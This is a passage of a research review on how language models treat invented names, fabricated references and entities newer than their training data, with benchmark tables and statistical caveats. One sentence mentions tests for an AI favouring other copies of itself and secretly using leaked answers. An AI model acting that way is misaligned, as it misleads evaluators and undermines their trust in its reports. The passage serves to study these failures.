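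The effect isn't universal, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted invented entities about equally often when asked whether they existed and when asked what they were. But it accepted 35.0% of invented terms when asked what they meant, compared with 2.8% when asked whether they existed. Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern for terms, accepting 14.3% on questions about existence and 0.9% on questions about dates.

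These questions differ in more than presupposition. A model has nothing from which to derive a specific date for a term absent from its training data, but it can often piece together a meaning from the words in the term. Jung and Gonen suggest something similar about their more open-ended questions, such as how people use a thing or what resembles it. These allow a wider range of plausible answers, and they also produced more false acceptance than questions about dates and places. To isolate the effect of presupposition, a test would have to keep the attribute the same and change only the assumption, for instance by comparing "When was X founded?" with "Was X ever founded, and if so, when?"

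### Size, reasoning and specialist training

False acceptance does not clearly fall as models get larger, even though larger models know more real things and so have more reason to notice a name they don't know. Jung and Gonen tested five sizes of Qwen 3 on questions about where an invented entity was. False acceptance fell from 33% for the smallest model to 16% for the one with 14 billion parameters, then rose to 43% for the largest, with 32 billion. On the same questions, Llama 3 went from 4% at 8 billion parameters to 36% at 70 billion. In the tests by Bang and colleagues, the average over both tasks for Llama 3.1 rose from 13% at 8 billion parameters to 24% at 70 billion, then fell to 7% at 405 billion.

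Models of the same size can also differ a lot. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 41% of the invented names in *HalluLens*, compared with 24% for Llama 3.1 70B. The difference must come from how Meta trained the later version.

Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, did worse than most of the others on presupposing questions in PhantomBench. This is consistent with results from AbstentionBench, a broader test of unanswerable questions. But PhantomBench compares reasoning models with models from other families, so the difference could have other causes. GPT-OSS-20B allows a closer comparison because users can set how much it reasons. When Jung and Gonen raised the setting from low to medium, false acceptance on questions about where a term came from fell from 73% to 44%.

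The rates of 73% at the low setting and 44% at the medium setting don't show whether more reasoning helps, because at the medium setting the model often ran out of space before it reached an answer. It finished only 24.5% of its attempts at these questions, and the 44% covers only those. The true rate would be 11% if all the unfinished attempts had ended in abstention and 86% if all had ended in acceptance, and the low setting's rate lies within that range. At the high setting, so few attempts finished that Jung and Gonen did not report a rate.

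Specialist training also had mixed effects. MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma 3 4B, accepted 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. BioMistral accepted 76%, compared with 67% for Mistral 7B, the general model it is based on. SaulLM, a legal model also based on Mistral 7B, accepted 90% of invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model.

### Abstaining on real things

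A model that declines every question would never accept an invented concept, so Jung and Gonen also asked models the same questions about common concepts, which occur at least 500 times in Dolma. Most models abstained much more often on invented concepts than on common ones. But the three that did best on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of their success may just reflect a general tendency to abstain.

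*HalluLens* allows a similar check because Bang and colleagues also gave the same models short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia. The table compares those results with the average false acceptance on the two tasks with invented names.

| Model | Accepts invented names | Declines real questions | Answers real questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 83.1% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0% | 52.0% | 30.1% |
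| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% | 56.8% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.8% | 20.0% | 39.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 29.6% | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.9% | 56.7% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% | 52.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 83.5% | 1.1% | 24.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B accepts few invented names, but it also declines five out of six questions about real things. Llama 3.3 70B answers more questions about real things correctly than its predecessor of the same size but also accepts more invented names, so whatever Meta changed made the model more likely to answer in both cases. Models that decline fewer questions about real things don't always accept more invented names. Qwen 2.5 14B declines far fewer such questions than Claude 3 Sonnet and still accepts fewer invented names.

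Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *KGHaluBench* using only real entities. They asked 25 models for short overviews of random entries in Wikidata, a public database. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a recognisable account of 38.8% of the entries. Llama abstained on 31%, while Gemma abstained on under 3% and described the wrong thing for 59%. Gemma therefore answered more often than Llama without giving more recognisable accounts.

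Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to answer about only 2% of the real entities in *KGHaluBench* but about 71% of the invented ones in *PhantomBench* when asked what they were, which is the kind of selectivity one would want. GPT-OSS-20B declined on 56% of the real entities and, at low effort, only 38% of the invented ones. These figures don't show that GPT-OSS-20B is more likely to accept invented names than real ones, because the tests used different prompts and judges, and Robertson and colleagues asked for three specific facts in each overview. They do suggest that a model's abstention rate on one test doesn't carry over to the next.

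A reply that would be correct for an invented person can be overcautious for a real but obscure one. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked about 30 models for a biography of himself, a software researcher little known outside his field. Thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, made no factual errors, while Grok 4 made at least nine and gave him awards he never won. Qwen3-235B replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name, which Monperrus accepts as true but calls a different kind of failure.

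### Invented names as a stand-in for rare ones

Jung and Gonen also compared invented concepts with rare real ones, which occur at most 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of eight models, four question types and two kinds of concept (terms and entities), the abstention rate for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with the rate for rare concepts, but only 0.322 with the rate for common ones. When abstaining, most models also responded similarly to invented and rare concepts, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting that the user had misspelt something. With common concepts, they more often answered that the question did not apply, for example because the concept has no date.

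This is roughly what the theory predicts, because a model that barely remembers a rare concept has little to distinguish it from an invented one. Jung and Gonen conclude that researchers can use invented concepts as a proxy for rare ones. That would be convenient, because reliable answers to questions about thousands of rare things are hard to find.

The correlation is between average rates, so it shows only that models and questions with more abstention on invented concepts also tend to have more on rare ones. Two sets of rates can correlate strongly even if one is always 20 points higher, and the result doesn't show whether a model treats any particular rare name as it would an invented one. Jung and Gonen's scoring also counts "That does not exist" as an abstention for both invented and rare concepts, though it is false for rare ones. None of the five kinds of abstention in their finer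 classification is a flat denial. The comparison did not include new entities, though they resemble rare ones in leaving little trace in the training data.

### False claims inside abstentions

A model can abstain from answering about an invented entity and still make up related facts. Jung and Gonen closely read a small sample of 64 abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Of those 23, 11 (17% of the full sample) included something false or nonexistent. When asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that this was not a widely known aviation incident, but then described a November 2017 collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport. Qwen 3 8B's response also expressed doubt that the crash had happened, but described a derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane.

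A user who reads such a reply may well form a false belief, and perhaps hold it more firmly because the model has just appeared careful. The headline rates exclude these errors because the judge assesses only how the model treats the invented name.

### Stated confidence and repeated questions

UnknownBench, an earlier benchmark, measures confidence, unlike PhantomBench and the tasks with invented names in *HalluLens*. In *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it to ask models to state their confidence on questions about nonexistent concepts, questions with false premises and ordinary answerable questions. Most models did not consistently refuse the unanswerable questions or report low confidence on them. Instruction tuning and alignment training helped only a little. Stated confidence did not always match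 how sure the answer sounded. The models tested are now long out of date.

Later tests suggest that newer models still have this problem, although the tests don't isolate invented names. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tests models on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and on its much less documented Saudi counterpart. Some questions are traps that no article of the relevant law answers, so any article number a model cites in response is fabricated. The models gave their fabricated citations an average confidence of 0.91, and 91% of the fabrications had a confidence of at least 0.8. Average confidence was 0.95 for correct responses and 0.84 for incorrect ones. That gap is too small for any threshold to filter out the bad citations without also discarding most of the good ones. Of the 90 fabrications, 82 concerned the Saudi law.

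*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that, in four families of open models, stated confidence was higher for fabrications than for correct answers, with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36. The score is still informative, because reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72. But for the legal citations, confidence was slightly higher for correct answers, so treating high confidence as a warning sign would fail there. Stated confidence seems to depend on the type of question as much as on whether the model knows the answer.

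Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested whether a model's repeated answers agree. They had models produce references on a topic, then asked separately, several times over, who wrote each one. The models often recalled the correct authors for real references but often gave a different list each time for invented ones, and this held even for GPT-4. The method requires only more questions to the same model, without a search engine or database.

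Questions about who wrote a work suit this method well because a title gives little clue to the author, whereas a surname can hint at a birthplace. But errors can also repeat for another reason. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, wrong answers clustered on a few provisions of the Saudi law, and models cited Article 13 wrongly 12 times across many unrelated questions. A model that overuses one provision may well cite it again when someone repeats the question, and its matching answers would then look like knowledge.

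### The strongest current models

The most capable models in PhantomBench are Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, which date from 2025. Most of the recent results for stronger models concern real facts. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult questions about law, health, software and other fields without giving them access to the web. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining does not lower the score. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero in November 2025. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 on the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that drops the questions that had become too easy.

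The firm also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. This rate is closer to what happens with an absent name because it excludes the questions a model can answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly. So in roughly two thirds of the 32% of cases where it doesn't give a correct answer, it gives a wrong one instead of abstaining. These two models, among the best available, therefore behave very differently when they lack an answer, as do the small open models in PhantomBench.

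Anthropic's own tests show that a model can know more without abstaining more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is more accurate than Opus 4.8 but hallucinates factual claims slightly more, and that it surprisingly often stated an answer confidently when it was unsure. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, similarly reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, for about the same net score.

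These figures can't replace a test with invented names. A model that guesses at a fact it only partly recalls about a real company might still decline to answer about a company absent from its training data, and GPT-OSS-20B shows that a model's response can depend heavily on how the question is worded. The honesty chapter of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers factual recall, honesty under pressure, favouritism towards other copies of Claude and the undisclosed use of leaked answers, but has no test with invented entities.

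The closest thing to a test with invented names is a false-premise test that Anthropic ran on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the results, the model responded honestly to 80% of the questions, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. The remaining 20% is a substantial share for such a strong model, but a false premise need not involve an invented name. For example, if a question asks why Marie Curie won three Nobel Prizes, a model can reject the premise by recalling that she won two, but it has no such fact to recall about an invented chemist.

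## Tests with real entities newer than the training data

Measuring false denials requires real things too new to be in a model's training data. Scientific papers work well because thousands appear every month, each has a title and a date, and public bibliographies record which ones exist. References to papers are also easy to fake, so a single test can include real and fake ones. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gave the same models real and fabricated references under the same prompt.

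### One prompt for real and fabricated papers

The researchers wanted to know which tools can safely check bibliographies for fabricated references, as some conferences now do automatically. They give a model one reference in BibTeX, a text format that lists a paper's authors, title, venue and year, and sometimes its DOI, a permanent document identifier. They prompt the model to consider whether the title fits known work by these authors, whether the authors and venue are real, whether the year makes sense and whether the DOI looks properly formed. The model then labels the reference "valid", "hallucinated" or "uncertain", states a confidence between 0 and 1 and gives a brief reason. It cannot look anything up, and the prompt includes neither today's date nor a training cutoff.

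An "uncertain" reply is an abstention. Labelling a real paper "hallucinated" is a false denial, and labelling an invented one "valid" is a false acceptance. The labels don't fit these categories exactly, because "hallucinated" also covers real papers cited with wrong details, such as the wrong venue. A model that labels a genuine reference "hallucinated" may be rejecting only a detail, not the paper's existence. Kim and colleagues also produced most of their fabrications by altering references to real papers, for example by swapping two papers' author lists, so the share of fabrications a model catches is weak evidence of how it treats entirely invented papers.

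The main comparison is between an older and a recent set of references. The older set has 606 fabricated references and 513 real ones. Nearly all the real ones are to machine-learning papers from 2021 to 2023, but 22 are to preprints from February 2026. The recent set has 148 fabricated references and 300 real ones to conference papers from 2024 and 2025, which the researchers drew from the computer science bibliography DBLP.

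In the table, "false flags" is the share of real papers that a model labelled "hallucinated", and "detection" is the same share for fabricated references. Both exclude references that the model labelled "uncertain". A cutoff marked "by" is an upper limit that Kim and colleagues inferred, for instance from the release date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that Mistral publishes no cutoff.

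| Model | Training cutoff | False flags, older papers | False flags, recent papers | Detection, older set | Detection, recent set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | by Oct 2025 | 7.2% | 7.3% | 75.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | by Aug 2025 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 78.1% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jan 2025 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 47.6% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Aug 2025 | 22.8% | 41.3% | 76.7% | 89.9% |
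| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | 10.0% | 59.5% | 50.0% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Sep 2024 | 41.1% | 75.9% | 83.7% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | by Oct 2024 | 70.2% | 75.9% | 91.1% | 98.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | by Aug 2024 | 14.6% | 76.3% | 61.4% | 93.9% |
| Mistral Large | by mid-2025 | 25.0% | 79.3% | 71.6% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | Jun 2025 | 53.3% | 80.9% | 86.0% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jul 2024 | 62.3% | 85.6% | 89.6% | no result |
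| Qwen3-VL-235B | by Jun 2025 | 55.1% | 88.7% | 86.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-5.1 called 41.1% of the real older papers fabricated, and 75.9% of the real recent ones. Eight of the twelve models flagged more than half of the recent papers. Only the two Claude models kept their rate for recent papers about where it was for older ones. (DeepSeek-R1 has no detection rate for the recent set because technical errors left all 148 fabricated references without a verdict.)

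Most models also detected a larger share of the fabricated references in the recent set, but this doesn't show better judgement. A model that flagged references at random would flag real and fabricated ones at the same rate, so the gap between the two rates matters more than either rate alone. The gap shrank from 47 percentage points to 18 for Llama 4 Maverick and from 43 to 20 for GPT-5.1.

The results are starker for references dated 2025, where GPT-5.1 flagged all the fabricated ones and 99.3% of the real ones, so its verdicts barely helped to distinguish them. Bayes' rule predicts roughly this for a reasoner that recognises neither kind, but such a reasoner would abstain, and GPT-5.1 chose "uncertain" for only 9 of the 448 references. Accepting every reference in the recent set would have been more accurate, since two thirds of them are real and GPT-5.1 labelled only about 48% correctly.

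GPT-5.1 falsely flagged 56.2% of the real references dated 2024. Kim and colleagues count all of these papers as later than its cutoff, but several of the conferences took place before September 2024, and authors often post preprints months earlier. GPT-5.1 probably flagged some of the papers because they were obscure rather than new. GPT-5.4, whose training data run to August 2025, still flagged 28.0% of the real papers from 2024 and 56.8% of those from 2025. A later cutoff helps a great deal, but a model may learn so little about a typical conference paper in its training data that it denies the paper exists.

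### Confidence and stability

The models stated their confidence in each verdict, which could in principle have warned users about the false denials. On the older set, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6, 19 for GPT-5.1 and 32 for DeepSeek-V3.2. When Kim and colleagues discarded the 10% of verdicts in which each model was least confident, Opus 4.7's false flags fell from 15.4% to 9.8%, but DeepSeek-V3.2's fell only from 70.2% to 69.9%. A confidence threshold can therefore remove some of Opus's errors, but it does little for DeepSeek, which stated about the same confidence in its false denials as in its other verdicts.

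The 15.4% for Opus is twice the figure in the table because it comes from a later run. Vendors can change the system behind a model's name, and when Kim and colleagues repeated the test on older papers in September 2026, Opus flagged many more papers, both fabricated and real, than it had in May. They therefore compare older and recent papers only within the May run. Results for recent papers also varied. Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12.0% of them on 5 May, 29% in a smaller sample on 28 May and 18.6% in July, so the 12.0% is not a fixed property of the model. GPT-5.1 still flagged far more than Sonnet in the smaller sample, at 93%.

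The wording of the prompt also affects the false-flag rate. Across four versions tested on 150 older references, a model's rate varied by 10 to 37 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

### Recency, provider and memory

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 may have done well for several reasons that this design cannot separate. They have some of the latest cutoffs in the table, so fewer of the papers were new to them. Both are Anthropic models, so the cause could be something in Anthropic's training unrelated to cutoff dates. DBLP is also public, so their training data may include the records that Kim and colleagues sampled, in which case the models accepted these papers from memory.

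Recency alone can't explain how often models flagged the papers. Qwen3-235B has a listed cutoff of June 2025 and still flagged 80.9% of the recent papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash share a vendor and a cutoff, but Flash flagged more than twice as many as Pro. Kim and colleagues attribute that difference to post-training, which is plausible, though Pro may also retain more papers from training.

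The effect does not seem confined to one provider. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a cutoff about as late as those of the Claude models. In the smaller sample of 28 May, it flagged 36% of the real papers, far closer to Sonnet's 29% than to GPT-5.1's 93%. It too did worse on newer papers, flagging 29% of those from 2024 and 45% of those from 2025.

To test the role of memory, Kim and colleagues gave three models only the titles and years of 150 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to name each paper's authors and venue. They counted a paper as recalled if the surnames common to the model's answer and the true list made up at least half of all the different surnames in the two lists. They then compared these results with the same models' verdicts on the full references.

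| Model | Papers recalled | Labelled "hallucinated" | Labelled "uncertain" | Accepted, if recalled | Accepted, if not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 92% | 0% | – | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 24% | 23% | 87% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 13% | 1% | 91% | 84% |

If Opus 4.7 had accepted papers only from memory, it should have rejected or doubted most of those it could not recall, but it accepted 84% of them. Kim and colleagues read this as a sign of calibration rather than memorisation. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because naming a paper's authors from its title is harder than recognising a reference that already includes them. Opus has probably seen some of the papers it could not recall, and Kim and colleagues treat this recall test as a lower bound on memorisation.

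If Opus really didn't know these papers, it must have accepted them because they looked right, since it almost never answered "uncertain". That policy works well when most references are genuine and many fabrications have visible faults, such as a future year or placeholder author names, but it would fail on a carefully invented paper. Sonnet 4.6's answers better reflected the limits of its knowledge. It accepted half of the papers it could not recall, abstained on about a quarter and flagged the rest.

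### Reminding models of their cutoff

The usual prompt gave models little reason to consider dates, so Kim and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a note at the end. In it, they reminded the model that its training data have a cutoff and told it to answer "uncertain" if the paper could be newer than the data or if it could not confidently recall the paper. The note ended with "Do not guess." They gave this version to four models, which judged the recent set and a sample of 150 older references, half of them real.

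| Model | False flags, recent papers, usual prompt | False flags, recent papers, with the note | "Uncertain", recent set, with the note | "Uncertain", older set, usual prompt | "Uncertain", older set, with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% | 47.0% | 19.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
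| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% | 9.7% | 48.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% |

With the option to abstain, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B both had false-flag rates of zero, but the rate counts only the references that a model judged. Of the 448 references, GPT-5.1 judged about 25 and Qwen3-235B judged one, so the zeros are weak evidence of how either model would do if it had to judge every reference.

The original prompt already allowed these models to answer "uncertain", so the 75.9% for GPT-5.1 reflects its default response to unfamiliar papers rather than an inability to abstain. Whether the new default is better depends on the use. A reviewer who gets "uncertain" for nearly every recent reference learns nothing about those references but has no false accusations to deal with.

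GPT-5.1 also abstained on about half of the older references, and Qwen3-235B on nearly all of them. Kim and colleagues call this blanket abstention. The note may be partly responsible, because it gives two conditions for answering "uncertain". A model that follows the instruction about recall should also abstain on many papers from 2022, because there is little text about most of them. A test of whether a model can use dates would need a note that mentions only the cutoff, preferably with the month. Every reference already states its year, so a model that can identify its own cutoff could compare the two.

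Sonnet 4.6 came closest to doing this. Its abstentions rose to 48.9% on the recent set but only to 8.7% on the older one. If it abstained equally often on real and fabricated recent references, then with the note it called about 5% of all the real recent papers fabricated, accepted 46% and left 49% undecided. The note had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it gave a verdict on a real paper, it still called the paper fabricated nearly half the time.

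### What a flag is worth

Most references in a real bibliography are genuine, which makes false flags far more costly than the rates above suggest. Let q be the share of references that are fabricated, d the detection rate and f the false-flag rate. The precision, or the share of flagged references that really are fabricated, is

precision = q·d / (q·d + (1 − q)·f)

Kim and colleagues use 2% as a realistic value for q. Suppose GPT-5.1 checks 1,000 references to older papers, of which 20 are fabricated. It catches 0.837 × 20, or about 17, and wrongly flags 0.411 × 980, or about 403. Its precision is 17 out of 420, or 4.0%. With 1,000 recent references, it catches about 19 and wrongly flags about 744. Its precision is then 2.5%, so a flagged recent reference is half a percentage point more likely to be fabricated than an unchecked one.

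The same calculation for other models, using the rates from the first table, gives the following.

| Model | Precision, older papers | Precision, recent papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.6% | 16.7% |

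Even Opus 4.7 would raise about five false alarms for every fabrication it caught. Gemini 2.5 Pro is nearly as precise as Opus on older papers, but on recent ones it would raise almost 20 false alarms for every fabrication it caught. These figures assume that fabrications in real bibliographies are as easy to spot as those in the test. They also depend heavily on q, which nobody knows well. If q were 0.5%, GPT-5.1's precision on recent papers would be 0.6%.

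Real bibliographies mix old and new papers, and false alarms are more common among the new ones. If one in five genuine references is recent, Gemini 2.5 Flash would wrongly flag about 78 older papers and 117 recent ones in a list of 1,000 references with 20 fabrications. Recent papers would make up a fifth of the genuine references but three fifths of those wrongly flagged, so most of the suspicion would fall on authors in fast-moving fields.

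### When a lookup finds nothing

A missing record can mislead a model with access to a database, just as a missing memory can. Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 run up to five searches per reference in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, which hold records of scholarly papers. On the older set, its detection rate rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, but its false flags also rose, from 41.1% to 47.8%. Sonnet 4.6 flagged 43.1% of the real papers when it had access to a program that searches several databases, compared with 12.7% from memory alone.

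The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. This is a poor rule because each database covers only part of the literature. If three databases each independently lacked a third of all real papers, about 70% of real papers would be missing from at least one database, but less than 4% would be missing from all three.

Kim and colleagues checked this without a language model. They searched the three databases for every reference in the older set and counted a match if a record's title was at least 85% similar. When they flagged every reference missing from at least one database, they wrongly flagged 72.9% of the real papers. Flagging only references missing from all three reduced that rate to 4.9%, using the same searches.

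Detection fell from 83.5% to 25.1% under the stricter rule. Many of the fabrications combine a real title with false details, so a checker has to compare the details as well as search for the title. bibtex-updater, a program from the same research group, does both. It flagged 5.1% of the real papers in the older set and 82.0% of the fabricated ones, while leaving about 14% of all references undecided. Its developers built it alongside the benchmark, so they present these figures as an upper bound. In a separate test on biomedical papers, it left 71% of the real ones undecided. That leaves a lot of work for a human reviewer, but the program does not count references it could not verify as evidence against the authors.

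Bibliographic databases, like language models, can lack recent papers. According to Kim and colleagues, Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar take weeks to months to add new preprints, while arXiv has the preprints immediately but not the published conference versions. A search in any one of them may therefore miss the same papers that are missing from a model's training data. If a model doesn't recognize a recent paper and a database search doesn't find it, the two results are not independent evidence that the paper doesn't exist.

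A failed request can also cause a false denial if the software records it as "no such paper." During the experiments, Semantic Scholar rejected the researchers' access key, and OpenAlex had begun to require a key that their program did not supply.

A more careful system reports only that its own collection lacks the document. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that groups can run on their own computers, tests this. With web access off, the assistant gets the same task under two conditions that differ only in whether its local index contains a source document. The document is real in both cases, so when it is missing, the assistant should say that it is not in the collection, not that it does not exist. Few tests of language models control absence this exactly, because researchers cannot remove a single paper from a model's weights in the same way.

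### Events, products and organisations

Papers are an unusual kind of entity, with a fixed format and a high share of technical words. Earlier research used a wider range of entities. In *Entity Cloze By Date*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected about 2,100 entities that first appeared between 2017 and 2021, including Hurricane Ida, the Apple Card and the television series *Emily in Paris*. They sorted these by year using dates from Wikidata, and left out people because someone may become prominent decades after birth, which leaves no obvious date to assign.

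The researchers hid a few words in sentences from each entity's Wikipedia article and used perplexity to measure how well three language models of the time predicted them. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The perplexity of T5, a Google model, was 15.4 for entities from 2017 to 2019 and 19.4 for those from 2020 and 2021, which its training data could not contain. Adding the first sentence of the article, which says what the entity is, lowered perplexity for the newer entities to 13.6.

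In the same study, Onoe and colleagues replaced each new entity's name with the words "the entity", and T5's perplexity rose from 19.4 to 26.7. The name must have helped even though it was not in T5's training data, perhaps because a name such as "Hurricane Ida" shows what kind of thing the entity is. Onoe and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise may come from the awkward wording. The models in this study could only fill in text, so it measures how well they predict text about new entities, not whether they would admit ignorance or deny that the entities exist.

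In a later test, *RealFactBench*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked models to label news claims from fact-checking websites and other sources as true, false or "Unknown". GPT-4o's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 70.1 on claims from before 2024 to 48.7 on claims from 2025. (The paper calls this score accuracy.) The correlation between its verdicts and the truth fell from 0.41 to about zero, so it did no better than guessing on the newer claims. Yet it answered "Unknown" for only 29.0% of them, up from 7.5% of the older ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the seven models, fell from 72.9 to 64.4 and answered "Unknown" for 9.0% of the newer claims.

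New claims often concern people and places that are well covered in a model's training data, so these figures apply to unfamiliar events more than to absent names. Yang and colleagues also use the same dates for every model, whatever its cutoff, and do not report how many of the errors on newer claims were true claims that a model rejected and how many were false claims that it accepted. HALLMARK is more informative here because it reports the two kinds of error separately.

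They also tested web search, which corrected 53% of GPT-4o's errors and raised its overall score from 64.5 to 83.8. But to save money, they searched only for claims the model had initially got wrong, so search had no chance to introduce new errors, and its true benefit is probably smaller. The experience with citation databases suggests that including the claims the model got right would make a meaningful difference.

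*CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of the cutoff by dividing about 20,000 Chinese news claims at each model's own cutoff date. Average accuracy was 77.3% for claims from before the cutoff and 70.4% for later ones. One false claim, from August 2024, was that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. The police found that no such case had occurred, but a model confirmed the story and cited a police report and a local government statement, both invented. The model falsely accepted an invented event, although one might have expected it to deny such recent news.

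Guo and colleagues write that small models tend to label most claims as misinformation, which would imply many false denials. Their results by topic contradict this for at least one model, Qwen 2.5 7B. About 79% of the claims about culture are true, and the model got 83% of the culture claims right, which it could not have done if it had called most of them false. It seems to have accepted most claims, so its low scores on other topics are better evidence of false acceptance than of false denial.

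The form of the request also mattered. When Guo and colleagues rephrased claims that had led GPT-4o into error as questions, only 14% of its explanations still contained fabricated facts, and more of them stated a lack of knowledge. A statement seems to prompt a model to add supporting details, much as a question that presupposes an invented festival prompts it to give a location.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained far more often on some tasks than on others. In the news quiz of Pęzik and colleagues, with questions such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on a certain date, each model declined 99% of the questions about events after that model's last drop in accuracy. In RealFactBench, GPT-4o answered "Unknown" for only 29.0% of the claims from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose "uncertain" for only 19.2% of the recent references in HALLMARK, even with a reminder of its cutoff. The prompts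 and materials differ, and the quiz's instructions encouraged abstention. But an open question about an unfamiliar event also gives a model few details to work from, whereas a model judging a claim or a reference has all the details in front of it and can base its verdict on how plausible they look.

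## Whether models know where their training data end

A model needs to know both its training cutoff and today's date to judge how likely it is that a minister it doesn't recognise is new. If it underestimates the time between the two dates, it will underestimate how many unfamiliar names are new.

Suppose a reasoner's data end in December 2023, but it places its cutoff in December 2024. A user asks about a minister who took office in June 2024. The reasoner starts from a 25% chance that she is invented and expects to recognise 90% of real ministers appointed before its cutoff. If it takes the chance of not recognising an invented name to be 97%, as above, then failing to recognise her multiplies the odds that she is invented by 0.97/0.10, or 9.7. This raises the chance that she is invented to 76%. With the right cutoff, it would have stayed at about 25%.

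Placing the cutoff too early causes the opposite problem. The reasoner may assume that an invented war of 2022 is missing from its data because it is too recent, or decline to state facts that it has. These are predictions about an ideal reasoner. For language models, researchers have mostly measured the dates themselves, not how a wrong date affects judgements about names.

### Today's date

A model's weights don't record when someone is using it, and some chatbots have argued with users about what year it is. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two methods to estimate which year models treat as the present.

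One method estimates a model's training cutoff from verb tense. It gives the model the words "In 1960 there" and adds up the probabilities of "was" and "were" as the next word, then does the same for "is", "are" and "will". It repeats this for other years, and the estimate is the first year for which the past tense is less probable than the present and future forms together. Across 13 models that had only been through pretraining, the estimate differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. The method of Cheng and colleagues, which finds the month whose text a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years on the same models.

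The other estimate is the average of a model's answers to ten prompts that request the current year in different ways, for example by asking for a story that begins with it. After pretraining, the answers of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example conversations, all ten prompts produced 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data. When the researchers added a constant to every year in those data, the stated year moved by almost exactly the same amount, so the model had picked up its answer from the dates in the examples.

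Both estimates are close to the training cutoff, so a model without a date in its prompt starts by assuming that hardly any time has passed since then. If it judged names on that basis, it would expect very few to be new, however long ago its data ended.

Putting the date in the prompt is not always a sufficient remedy, because a model can repeat that date and still use verb tenses that imply another year. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested 351 target years from 1900 to 2250 on a version of OLMo 2 1B that they had fine-tuned with a line giving the current year. When asked directly, the model gave the target year in 94.6% of cases. The year implied by its verb tenses matched the target in only six of the 351 cases (1.7%) and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

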